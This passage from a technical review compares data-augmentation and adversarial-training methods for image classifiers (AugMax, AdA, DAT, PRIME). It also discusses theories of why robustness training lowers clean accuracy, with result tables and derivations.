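Random chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, they also did better than AutoAugment, which chooses its distortions automatically and had 49.6% error. AutoAugment did better on ImageNet, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1 for random chains.

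### AugMax learns the blend

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept AugMix's random operations but replaced its random blending weights with the ones that raise the loss most:

$$\max_{m,\,w}\; L\big(\theta,\tilde x(m,w),y\big) \quad\text{with } 0\le m\le1,\; w_i\ge0,\; \textstyle\sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The search starts from random weights and takes up to ten steps of gradient ascent, or five on ImageNet. The network then trains on the original image and the hard blend with equal weight. A consistency loss penalizes differences between its predictions for the original, the hard blend and an ordinary AugMix version. Random blends therefore remain part of the training.

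This attack is much more limited than PGD, which can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. With three chains, the attack can adjust only three independent numbers, and its result is always a blend of four pictures. In a linear classifier, the loss is a convex function of the picture, so it is highest at one of those four pictures, and a complete search would return that picture unblended. Blending improved AugMix, so stopping the search early may help. When Wang and colleagues let the search run longer, corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 90.7% to 90.2%.

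The table gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.56 / 74.75 | 95.79 / 89.49 | 95.76 / 90.36 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 | 94.78 / 73.71 | 95.67 / 89.01 | 95.68 / 90.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 / 71.70 | 96.25 / 89.08 | 96.39 / 92.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.99 / 48.46 | 78.23 / 62.67 | 78.69 / 65.75 |
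| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 76.19 / 46.80 | 77.03 / 64.56 | 76.80 / 66.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-29 | 79.95 / 47.76 | 78.58 / 65.37 | 80.70 / 68.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.64 / 23.91 | 61.79 / 36.85 | 62.21 / 38.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.83 / 30.91 | 68.06 / 34.58 | 67.62 / 35.01 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, with DeepAugment | – | 65.32 / 45.84 | 64.43 / 46.55 |

Wang and colleagues report beating earlier methods by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. The 3.03 is for the best of three networks, and the average across all three is 1.9. The 0.71 is with DeepAugment added to both methods, and without it the margin is 0.43.

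On the smaller datasets, AugMax has higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in every comparison. On ImageNet it loses 2.2 points, or 5.4 with DeepAugment. AugMix loses 1.8 points on the same network, so most of AugMax's 2.2-point loss comes from the augmentation itself rather than the search for hard blends. The ResNet-50 that gained clean accuracy with AugMix was larger and trained for twice as long.

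AugMax also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new pictures that other researchers collected by repeating the process used to build the CIFAR-10 test set. A ResNeXt-29 classified 90.64% of them correctly with AugMax and 88.90% with AugMix or ordinary training. The difference is about 35 pictures and comes from one network per method, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

### How much is due to DuBIN?

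The AugMax networks in the table also use a different normalisation module, DuBIN (dual batch-and-instance normalisation), which splits each layer's features into two halves. One half goes through batch normalisation, with an auxiliary set of layers for the hard blends. The other half goes through instance normalisation, which rescales each picture's features using that picture alone. Wang and colleagues added DuBIN because AugMax without it was only slightly better than AugMix. They suspected that the hard blends vary too much for ordinary normalisation to handle well.

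They then trained a WRN-40-2 with each combination of augmentation and normalisation, using three random seeds. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent. "Dual batch" means auxiliary batch normalisation without instance normalisation.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Ordinary batch | 89.01 | 64.56 |
| AugMix | Dual batch | 89.11 | 64.07 |
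| AugMix | DuBIN | 89.74 | 65.02 |
| AugMax | Dual batch | 89.60 | 65.06 |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 90.67 | 66.35 |

Adding DuBIN to AugMix gains 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 on CIFAR-100-C. Replacing AugMix with AugMax while keeping DuBIN adds another 0.9 and 1.3 points. With dual batch normalisation instead, the same replacement adds 0.5 and 1.0 points, and the 0.5 is smaller than the standard deviation of the AugMax runs (0.62). AugMax's learned blend therefore seems to add about a point, while AugMix gained more than 15 points over ordinary training on the same network.

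Even this gain may not come entirely from hardness. AugMax adds a classification loss on its blends, which standard AugMix lacks. Its results also depend on λ, the weight of the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 10 to 1 reduced AugMax's corruption accuracy by 1.8 points, more than the learned blend had added. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues chose λ = 1 only for the ResNet-18, because it worked better there. That network has 65.75% corruption accuracy in the main results and 64.02% in a later comparison, probably because λ differed. With the lower figure, its lead over AugMix shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.4.

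### Harder variants did worse

The later comparison included several ways of making the samples harder, on the same ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100.

| Method | What the attack controls | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 77.99 | 48.46 |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.23 | 62.67 |
| AugMax | Blending weights | 78.52 | 64.02 |
| AdvMix | Strengths of the operations | 72.36 | 56.89 |
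| AdvMax | Strengths and blending weights | 56.61 | 38.65 |
| PGD training | Pixel values | 60.94 | 47.71 |
| AugMix and PGD training | Pixel values of extra samples | 61.68 | 51.39 |

When the attack set how far to rotate or shift a picture, both accuracies fell well below AugMix's. When it also set the blending weights, corruption accuracy fell almost ten points below that of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues conclude that hardness and variety complement each other and must be combined in the right way. The table also supports the reading that hardness is harmful except in small amounts. The PGD results are weaker evidence for this reading, since a smaller perturbation radius might have avoided much of the damage.

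### Attacks on an image-to-image network

To distort pictures, DeepAugment randomly disturbs the weights and internal signals of an image-to-image network. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, replaced the random disturbance with an attack. Their method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), takes an image-to-image network $c_\phi$ with weights φ and searches for the weight change δ that most raises the classifier's loss on the output:

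$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu\ \text{ for every layer } i .$$

At ν = 0.015, no layer's weights can change by more than 1.5% of their length. Small weight changes can shift the colours of the whole image, which a tiny pixel perturbation cannot do. A check weakens the change if the output looks too different from the original.

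The next table gives results for ResNet-50s and the version of AdA that attacks a super-resolution network. The ImageNet images were 128 pixels wide. The CIFAR-10-C column is plain percent error.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.17 | 29.37 | 74.88 | 82.40 |
| AdA | 93.37 | 15.47 | 73.05 | 79.59 |
| AugMix | 96.09 | 12.26 | 74.25 | 77.12 |
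| DeepAugment | 92.60 | 11.94 | 72.25 | 73.04 |
| AugMix and AdA | 96.15 | 9.40 | 74.31 | 73.59 |
| DeepAugment and AdA | 91.17 | 12.37 | 73.60 | 65.62 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.42 | 7.99 | 71.57 | 70.05 |
| All three | 94.92 | 7.83 | 72.03 | 64.31 |

On its own, AdA does worse on corrupted images than either random method. Attacking four image-to-image networks instead of one lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet to 75.03, which is still worse than DeepAugment's. This isn't an exact comparison of random and adversarial weight changes, because DeepAugment uses two networks and a wide range of hand-written perturbations.

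The evidence for hard augmentations is stronger when AdA is combined with random methods on ImageNet. Adding it to DeepAugment lowered mCE by 7.4 and raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, though clean accuracy was still 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, adding AdA to both random methods lowered corruption error by only 0.16 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points and accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 89.95% to 87.35%.

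### Attacks through a codebook

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used another kind of image-to-image network, a VQGAN. It represents each small region of a picture by the closest entry in a fixed codebook of 16,384 entries, then rebuilds the picture from those entries. Discrete adversarial training (DAT) uses the rebuilt picture, $Q(x)$, as follows.

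1. Rebuild the picture and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels of $Q(x)$.
2. Add this gradient, multiplied by α = 0.1, to the original picture.
3. Rebuild the result, $Q(x+\delta)$, and train on it with the original label.

The second rebuilding turns the small pixel change into a different choice of codebook entries. The pixel distance between the final picture and the original has no fixed limit. The next table shows results without and with DAT. All columns except mCE give percent accuracy.

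| Network | ImageNet | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 76.52 | 76.70 → 74.16 | 0.0 → 4.4 | 36.2 → 41.9 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 75.82 → 77.10 | 53.55 → 50.82 | 3.9 → 6.9 | 46.8 → 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.91 → 81.46 | 54.50 → 44.65 | 19.0 → 30.2 | 39.5 → 47.3 |
| ViT-Huge | 86.90 → 87.02 | 33.92 → 31.40 | 68.2 → 68.9 | 64.1 → 65.6 |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, though by only 60 images in 50,000 on ViT-Huge. Without other augmentations, the ResNet-50 gained little on common corruptions, far less than AugMix provides. The ViT-B/16's mCE improved by about ten points, even though its training recipe already included MixUp, CutMix and random distortions. Pyramid Adversarial Training, which uses no codebook, gave the same network 81.68% clean accuracy and an mCE of 44.95, so the discrete codes may not be essential.

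Mao and colleagues argue that DAT preserves clean accuracy because its adversarial images stay close to the clean distribution. As evidence, they report that batch normalisation statistics for DAT images are closer to those for clean images than the statistics for PGD images are. But such statistics predicted accuracy poorly in earlier tests of auxiliary normalisation, and DAT improved clean accuracy more on the ViT-B/16, which has no batch normalisation.

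Networks trained on pictures that were rebuilt but not attacked (α = 0) kept high clean accuracy but were less robust than under any other setting Mao and colleagues tried, so rebuilding could explain only part of the gain in robustness. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) reports a similar control for networks that learn from a larger model. There, using the gradient raised accuracy from 49.3% to 65.1% on ImageNet-R and from 24.0% to 31.8% on ImageNet-A, but lowered clean accuracy from 80.9% to 79.6%. The gradient therefore matters in these methods. However, neither control used random changes of the same size, so part of the benefit could come from making larger changes rather than from their direction.

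### PRIME and maximum entropy

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) also uses entropy, but of the distribution of transformations, not the network's predictions. Because nobody knows which corruptions a network will meet, *PRIME* uses the least committed distribution over transformations, which is the one with the highest entropy for a given average strength and smoothness. For example, if the only constraint on a number is its variance, the distribution with the highest entropy is a Gaussian.

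This leads to three families of random transformations with Gaussian coefficients. One filters the picture, one warps it smoothly and one changes its colours. For a colour value $u$ between 0 and 1, the change is

$$u\;\to\;u+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n u),\qquad \beta_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

which leaves 0 and 1 in place and bends everything in between. PRIME applies such transformations in random chains and blends the results with the original, much as AugMix does. Modas and colleagues set the maximum strengths by eye, keeping the strongest distortions that left the content recognisable. No attack is involved, and a person has checked that the range of distortions preserves the labels.

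The table gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | AugMix | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 / 74.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 | 94.2 / 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7 / 51.9 | 78.2 / 64.9 | 78.4 / 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 88.0 / 49.7 | 88.7 / 60.7 | 85.9 / 71.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 38.1 | 77.5 / 48.3 | 77.0 / 55.0 |

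No test here compares PRIME and AugMax directly, but each was compared with AugMix on a ResNet-18. PRIME beats AugMix in corruption accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and AugMax beats it by 0.9 and 3.1. PRIME's wider random distribution thus gained as much as AugMax's learned blend. However, PRIME's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a point below AugMix's, while AugMax's is level with it. On ImageNet, PRIME beats AugMix in corruption accuracy by 6.7 points, while AugMax, on a smaller network, beats it by 0.4.

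DAT, the adversarial method, was more useful when added to random augmentations than when used in place of them. Alone, it had an mCE of 74.2, worse than PRIME's 57.5. When each was combined with other augmentations, DAT did slightly better. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, AugMix and DAT had 77.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 50.8, compared with 75.5% and 51.3 for one trained with DeepAugment and PRIME.

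### Equal training cost

In Wang and colleagues' test, one ImageNet epoch for a ResNet-18 took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with standard adversarial training. An AugMix network could train for 45% more epochs in the time AugMax takes. Wang and colleagues trained both for the same number of epochs, so we don't know whether AugMix would close a gap of 0.4 points with the extra time. PRIME is also faster than AugMax. In Modas and colleagues' test, it took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix.

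No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to give random and adversarial augmentation the same training time. According to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), AugMix needs a constant amount of computation per batch, while methods that search for the worst variation need more as the number of search steps grows. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) suggests that random methods can benefit from longer training. It reports that combining synthetic images, style transfer and simple random distortions nearly eliminated overfitting, so networks kept improving when trained for 600 epochs. Adding a consistency loss like AugMix's helped little there, although it tripled the number of images per step.

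### Similarity to the test corruptions

A random method can also do well because its distortions happen to look like the test. Averaging several shifted copies of a picture, as AugMix can, produces something close to motion blur, even though AugMix excludes blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblance matters. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer $g$:

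$$v(t)=\mathbb E_x\left[g(t(x))-g(x)\right].$$

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $v$ to the closest of 100,000 transformations sampled from the method. The closest sample is used instead of the average because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error on the corruption low. When a model was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

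Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the distance between the augmentations and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception.

They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives percent error, and its last two columns give the improvement in percentage points over ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image.

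| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

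Every augmentation's gain is smaller on the new set. AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of their gains, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder.

The adversarial noise method of Rusak and colleagues is the only one in the table that chooses its samples to be hard. On the new corruptions, it keeps about 40% of its gain. Most of that comes from blue-noise sampling, which scatters dark pixels over the picture much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Its average gain on the other nine is 0.6 points, compared with 3.0 for AugMix. The comparison is approximate because the adversarial noise results come from a released network with different training settings.

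AugMax, AdA, DAT and PRIME all appeared after this test, so it is uncertain whether their gains would hold up. AugMax uses the same operations as AugMix, so its augmentations probably resemble the test corruptions in the same ways. PRIME's random filters can blur a picture, as some of the test corruptions do. Calian and colleagues found that changing the weights of their super-resolution network could closely imitate every corruption in CIFAR-10-C except brightness and snow. They saw this as evidence that AdA covers the corruptions a network may encounter, but it also means that AdA's score on CIFAR-10-C may overstate its robustness to other kinds of corruption.

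## Why does clean accuracy fall in some settings and not in others?

Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points, but AdvProp raised clean accuracy on large ImageNet networks. AugMix raised it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and lowered it on a ResNet-18. The two-distribution hypothesis attributes such losses to pooled normalisation statistics, but a vision transformer that pooled no statistics also lost a little accuracy. More general explanations are that accurate and robust classifiers may need different features, that training sets may be too small, or that current training methods may fail to find an existing good classifier. Most of this theory concerns adversarial accuracy, and its conclusions can differ for distribution shift.

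### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

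The first feature is reliable but imperfect. Each of the others is almost useless alone, but their average is very informative. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label 51.2% of the time, while the average of all of them predicts it 99.9% of the time. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two simple classifiers under this model.

| Test data | Averages the weak features | Uses only the reliable feature |
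|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| Attack with ε = 0.06 | 0.1 | 95.0 |
| Attack with ε = 0.01 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 | 98.3 | 80.7 |
| 0.06 subtracted from every feature | 50.1 | 95.0 |

Tsipras and colleagues prove a bound for every possible classifier. If ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{adversarial accuracy}\le\frac{p\,\delta}{1-p}.$$

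With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

The proof depends on how often the reliable feature conflicts with the weak ones. On clean data they conflict 5% of the time, when the reliable feature is wrong. An attacker with ε = 2η can shift all the weak features so that they look exactly like those of the other class. The conflict rate then rises to 95%, and the reliable feature is right in those cases. The classifier can't tell an attacked conflict from a clean one, so it follows the reliable feature equally often in both. If its clean error is 1%, it can follow that feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it is then right at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. Going against all the features when they agree would add clean errors for a much smaller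 gain under attack.

The bound does not apply at a smaller radius because the attacker can no longer make one class look like the other. At ε = 0.01, the mean of each weak feature falls only from 0.03 to 0.02, and the average still predicts the label 97.7% of the time. The radius also determines how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues show that when ε ≥ 2η, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so clean accuracy falls from over 99% to 95%. Roughly, a feature remains useful under attack only if its correlation with the label exceeds ε. Real features vary in strength, so a growing radius would remove more of them, which is consistent with the small losses at small radii on CIFAR-10.

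They checked this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. The published accuracies for this experiment contain an error. The adversarially trained classifier is listed at 70.1% on clean test digits and 74.7% on attacked ones, but a worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy on the same digits.

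The bound does not imply a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. In the table, random noise far larger than the attack barely affects the average of the weak features, because the noise cancels out, but the classifier that resists attacks does much worse in the same noise. Subtracting a small constant from every feature has the opposite effect, because it moves all the weak features together. So in this model, adversarial training can lower accuracy when a shift changes the weak features independently and raise it when the shift moves them in the same direction.

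### Correctly labelled samples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that a person is already an accurate and robust classifier, since people don't notice typical adversarial perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection by pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. A network that stopped using those features could lose accuracy.

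Raghunathan and colleagues show that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect and fully robust predictor exists, because the training set is finite. Their example is a linear regression with three inputs and correct output $x^\top\theta^\star$. Suppose $\theta^\star=(1,0,1)$ and the only training sample is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weight vectors fit this sample, and the learner chooses the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Suppose also the inputs are uncorrelated, and the first has a mean square of 1 and the second a mean square of 10. Only the first weight is wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error on clean data is 1.

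Now add the sample (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The shortest vector that fits both samples is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first two weights are each wrong by 0.5, so the clean error is

$$0.5^2\times 1+0.5^2\times 10=2.75.$$

The new sample carries correct information, but it only fixes the sum of the first two weights. The preference for short vectors splits that sum evenly, which introduces an error in the input that varies most. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the mean squares of the first two inputs, and $a$ and $b$ their true weights. The extra sample raises clean error exactly when

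$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(a-b)^2}{4}>\lambda_1a^2+\lambda_2b^2,$$

where the left side is the error with the extra sample and the right side is the error without it. With the weights above, this means that $\lambda_2$ must be more than three times $\lambda_1$. If the two were equal, the extra sample would halve the error.

Raghunathan and colleagues also identify cases in which extra samples can't raise clean error. In one, the samples together determine every weight, so the problem disappears with enough varied data. In another, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares, so test error treats all weights equally, as the learner does when it picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

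In a second example, the true function is a staircase and the learner fits a smooth curve. With a few ordinary samples, it finds a straight line that follows the staircase quite well. Adding samples near each original makes the curve match the flat steps there, but it becomes very inaccurate where there is little data. More generally, clean error can rise a lot only if the true function is more complex than the one the learner finds without the extra samples.

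This argument bears more directly on distribution shift than the bound of Tsipras and colleagues does. It applies whether the extra samples come from an attack, a random rotation or a blend, so even AugMix could lower clean accuracy in this way. However, the theorem covers only linear regression without label noise, and it doesn't show how often deep networks lose clean accuracy for this reason.

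### Training-set size and self-training

The two explanations make different predictions about large training sets: the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy disappears in the regression example but remains in the model with weak features, however much data the learner has. The measurements don't show which explanation is right. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when samples were few, especially on MNIST, and lowered it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images.

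Raghunathan and colleagues report that Min and colleagues (2020) proved that, with a weak attacker, the gap in clean error first grows and then shrinks to zero as data accumulate. With a strong attacker, whose changes are large enough to alter the correct answer, the gap remains. Min and colleagues confirmed this only in simulations. The CIFAR-10 curve is consistent with a gap that closes completely, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to show whether the gap would close.

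If a lack of data causes the loss, unlabelled pictures may help. Robust self-training works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with an ordinary loss on the clean pictures and a robust loss on perturbed ones.

In the regression example, this means choosing, from the weight vectors that fit both samples, the one whose predictions are closest on average to the ordinary learner's. The second input varies more in the unlabelled data, so the learner puts most of the sum on the first weight. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a clean error of 1/11, or about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never raises clean error above the ordinary learner's and makes the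 error under perturbation equal to the clean error.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation radius of 8/255. TRADES is a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between predictions on clean and perturbed images. The table shows the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 in percent.

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean | Adversarial |
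|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training recovers 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that PGD training lost, and it also raises adversarial accuracy. Lack of data therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss. But ordinary self-training on the same images reaches 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points more than robust self-training. With a small perturbation radius, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary supervised training at every training-set size, but this comparison, like the first, gave only robust self-training the unlabelled data.

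The kind of perturbation also matters. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network on rotated and shifted pictures, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1% with random changes and to 95.0% with the worst of ten changes. Robust self-training raised both to 95.8%. They didn't test any of these networks on common corruptions.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image data. They call a dataset r-separated if every two samples from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to attacks that move an image by less than r, because the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class.

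They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as "dog".

| Dataset | Between training pictures | From test to training pictures | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

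Every distance exceeds 2ε once Yang and colleagues exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets. They conclude that the conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't arise in real image data, because it occurs in a setting where the classes overlap, since the features follow unbounded normal distributions.

The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because finite samples from the overlapping distribution would pass the same test. The ℓ∞ distance between two samples is their largest difference in any one feature, and with 10,000 weak features, that difference is almost always large. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is 0.12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distribution. Their argument therefore shows only that an accurate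 and robust classifier could exist.

Even if such a classifier exists, the construction doesn't show how to learn it, because it requires the location of every possible picture in each class. A learner that used only the training pictures would be close to a nearest-neighbour classifier. It could mislabel a new picture that is far from the training pictures in the wrong classes, because the picture may be even farther from those in its own class.

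On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of clean test pictures, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 50 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures. The network can fit the training data, so a simple lack of capacity doesn't explain its lower clean test accuracy on this dataset. Poor generalisation would follow from the finite-data argument, but a network that memorised samples from the weak-feature model could show a similar gap.

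Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 85.2%. The effect was larger on SVHN, where the clean accuracy of a version of robust self-training without unlabelled images rose from 92.4% to 95.2%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on SVHN, so a small loss remained. On MNIST, with a perturbation radius of 0.1, the larger of two networks had 99.5% clean accuracy with both ordinary and adversarial training. Part of the loss is evidently avoidable, and there may be none on an easy task, but no method in these experiments eliminated it on CIFAR-10.

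### Losses in particular classes

Average clean accuracy can stay the same while some classes get worse. If ten of the thousand ImageNet classes each lose 20 points, average accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, and one more correct picture in each of a hundred other classes would cancel the loss in the average. The small average changes reported for AdvProp, EntProp and AugMix don't rule this out. Such a loss is also hard to detect in any one class, because a class with 80% accuracy has a standard error of almost six points on its 50 validation pictures.

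Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which random cropping raised average accuracy but substantially lowered it for certain classes. To measure the effect of adversarial training, they fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for ten epochs with ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.03, using either the original labels or modified ones. The modified labels give 97% of the weight to the picture's class and 3% to an extra label for the transformation applied to it. The table gives error rates in percent, except for the spread, which is the standard deviation of clean error across classes in percentage points.

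| Training | Clean | Spread across classes | Common corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9 | 15.7 | 58.1 | 94.1 |
| Adversarial | 32.2 | 17.8 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial, changed labels | 26.7 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 32.7 |

Adversarial training increased the spread between classes by only 2.1 points, while average error rose by 11.3 points. Losses in particular classes that the average hides are therefore not the main problem at this radius. The spread can't be used to tell which classes lost accuracy, or whether the same classes did badly before. Error under attack fell but error on common corruptions rose, so resistance to attacks is a poor proxy for robustness to distribution shift here.

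The changed labels reversed about half of both the loss in clean accuracy and the increase in spread. Their effect under attack is less certain, because an error only six points above the clean error is surprisingly low for this radius, and Amerehi and Healy report results only for PGD.

Giving the weaker classes more weight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which adversarial training made accuracy differ between classes, and reweighting the classes during training lowered overall performance. The 2025 results make it plausible that the gentler methods reduce accuracy on some classes, but they come from a radius at which the average drop in accuracy is already large.

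### Perturbing samples near the decision boundary

Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as hard to handle and lists conflicting features and a lack of unlabelled data among the problems researchers have addressed. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the trade-off to training images close to the boundary between classes. Some earlier methods gave these images more weight, while others perturbed them less.

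Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that an attack could cause to be misclassified using a tenth of that radius. Reducing the perturbation on these samples to a tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final adversarial accuracy, but a suitable small perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the other images made the network much less resistant to attack.

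Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller fixed perturbation for boundary samples. It also perturbs two augmented versions of each picture and blends the results. A consistency loss then penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the average of its predictions for the two unperturbed versions, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

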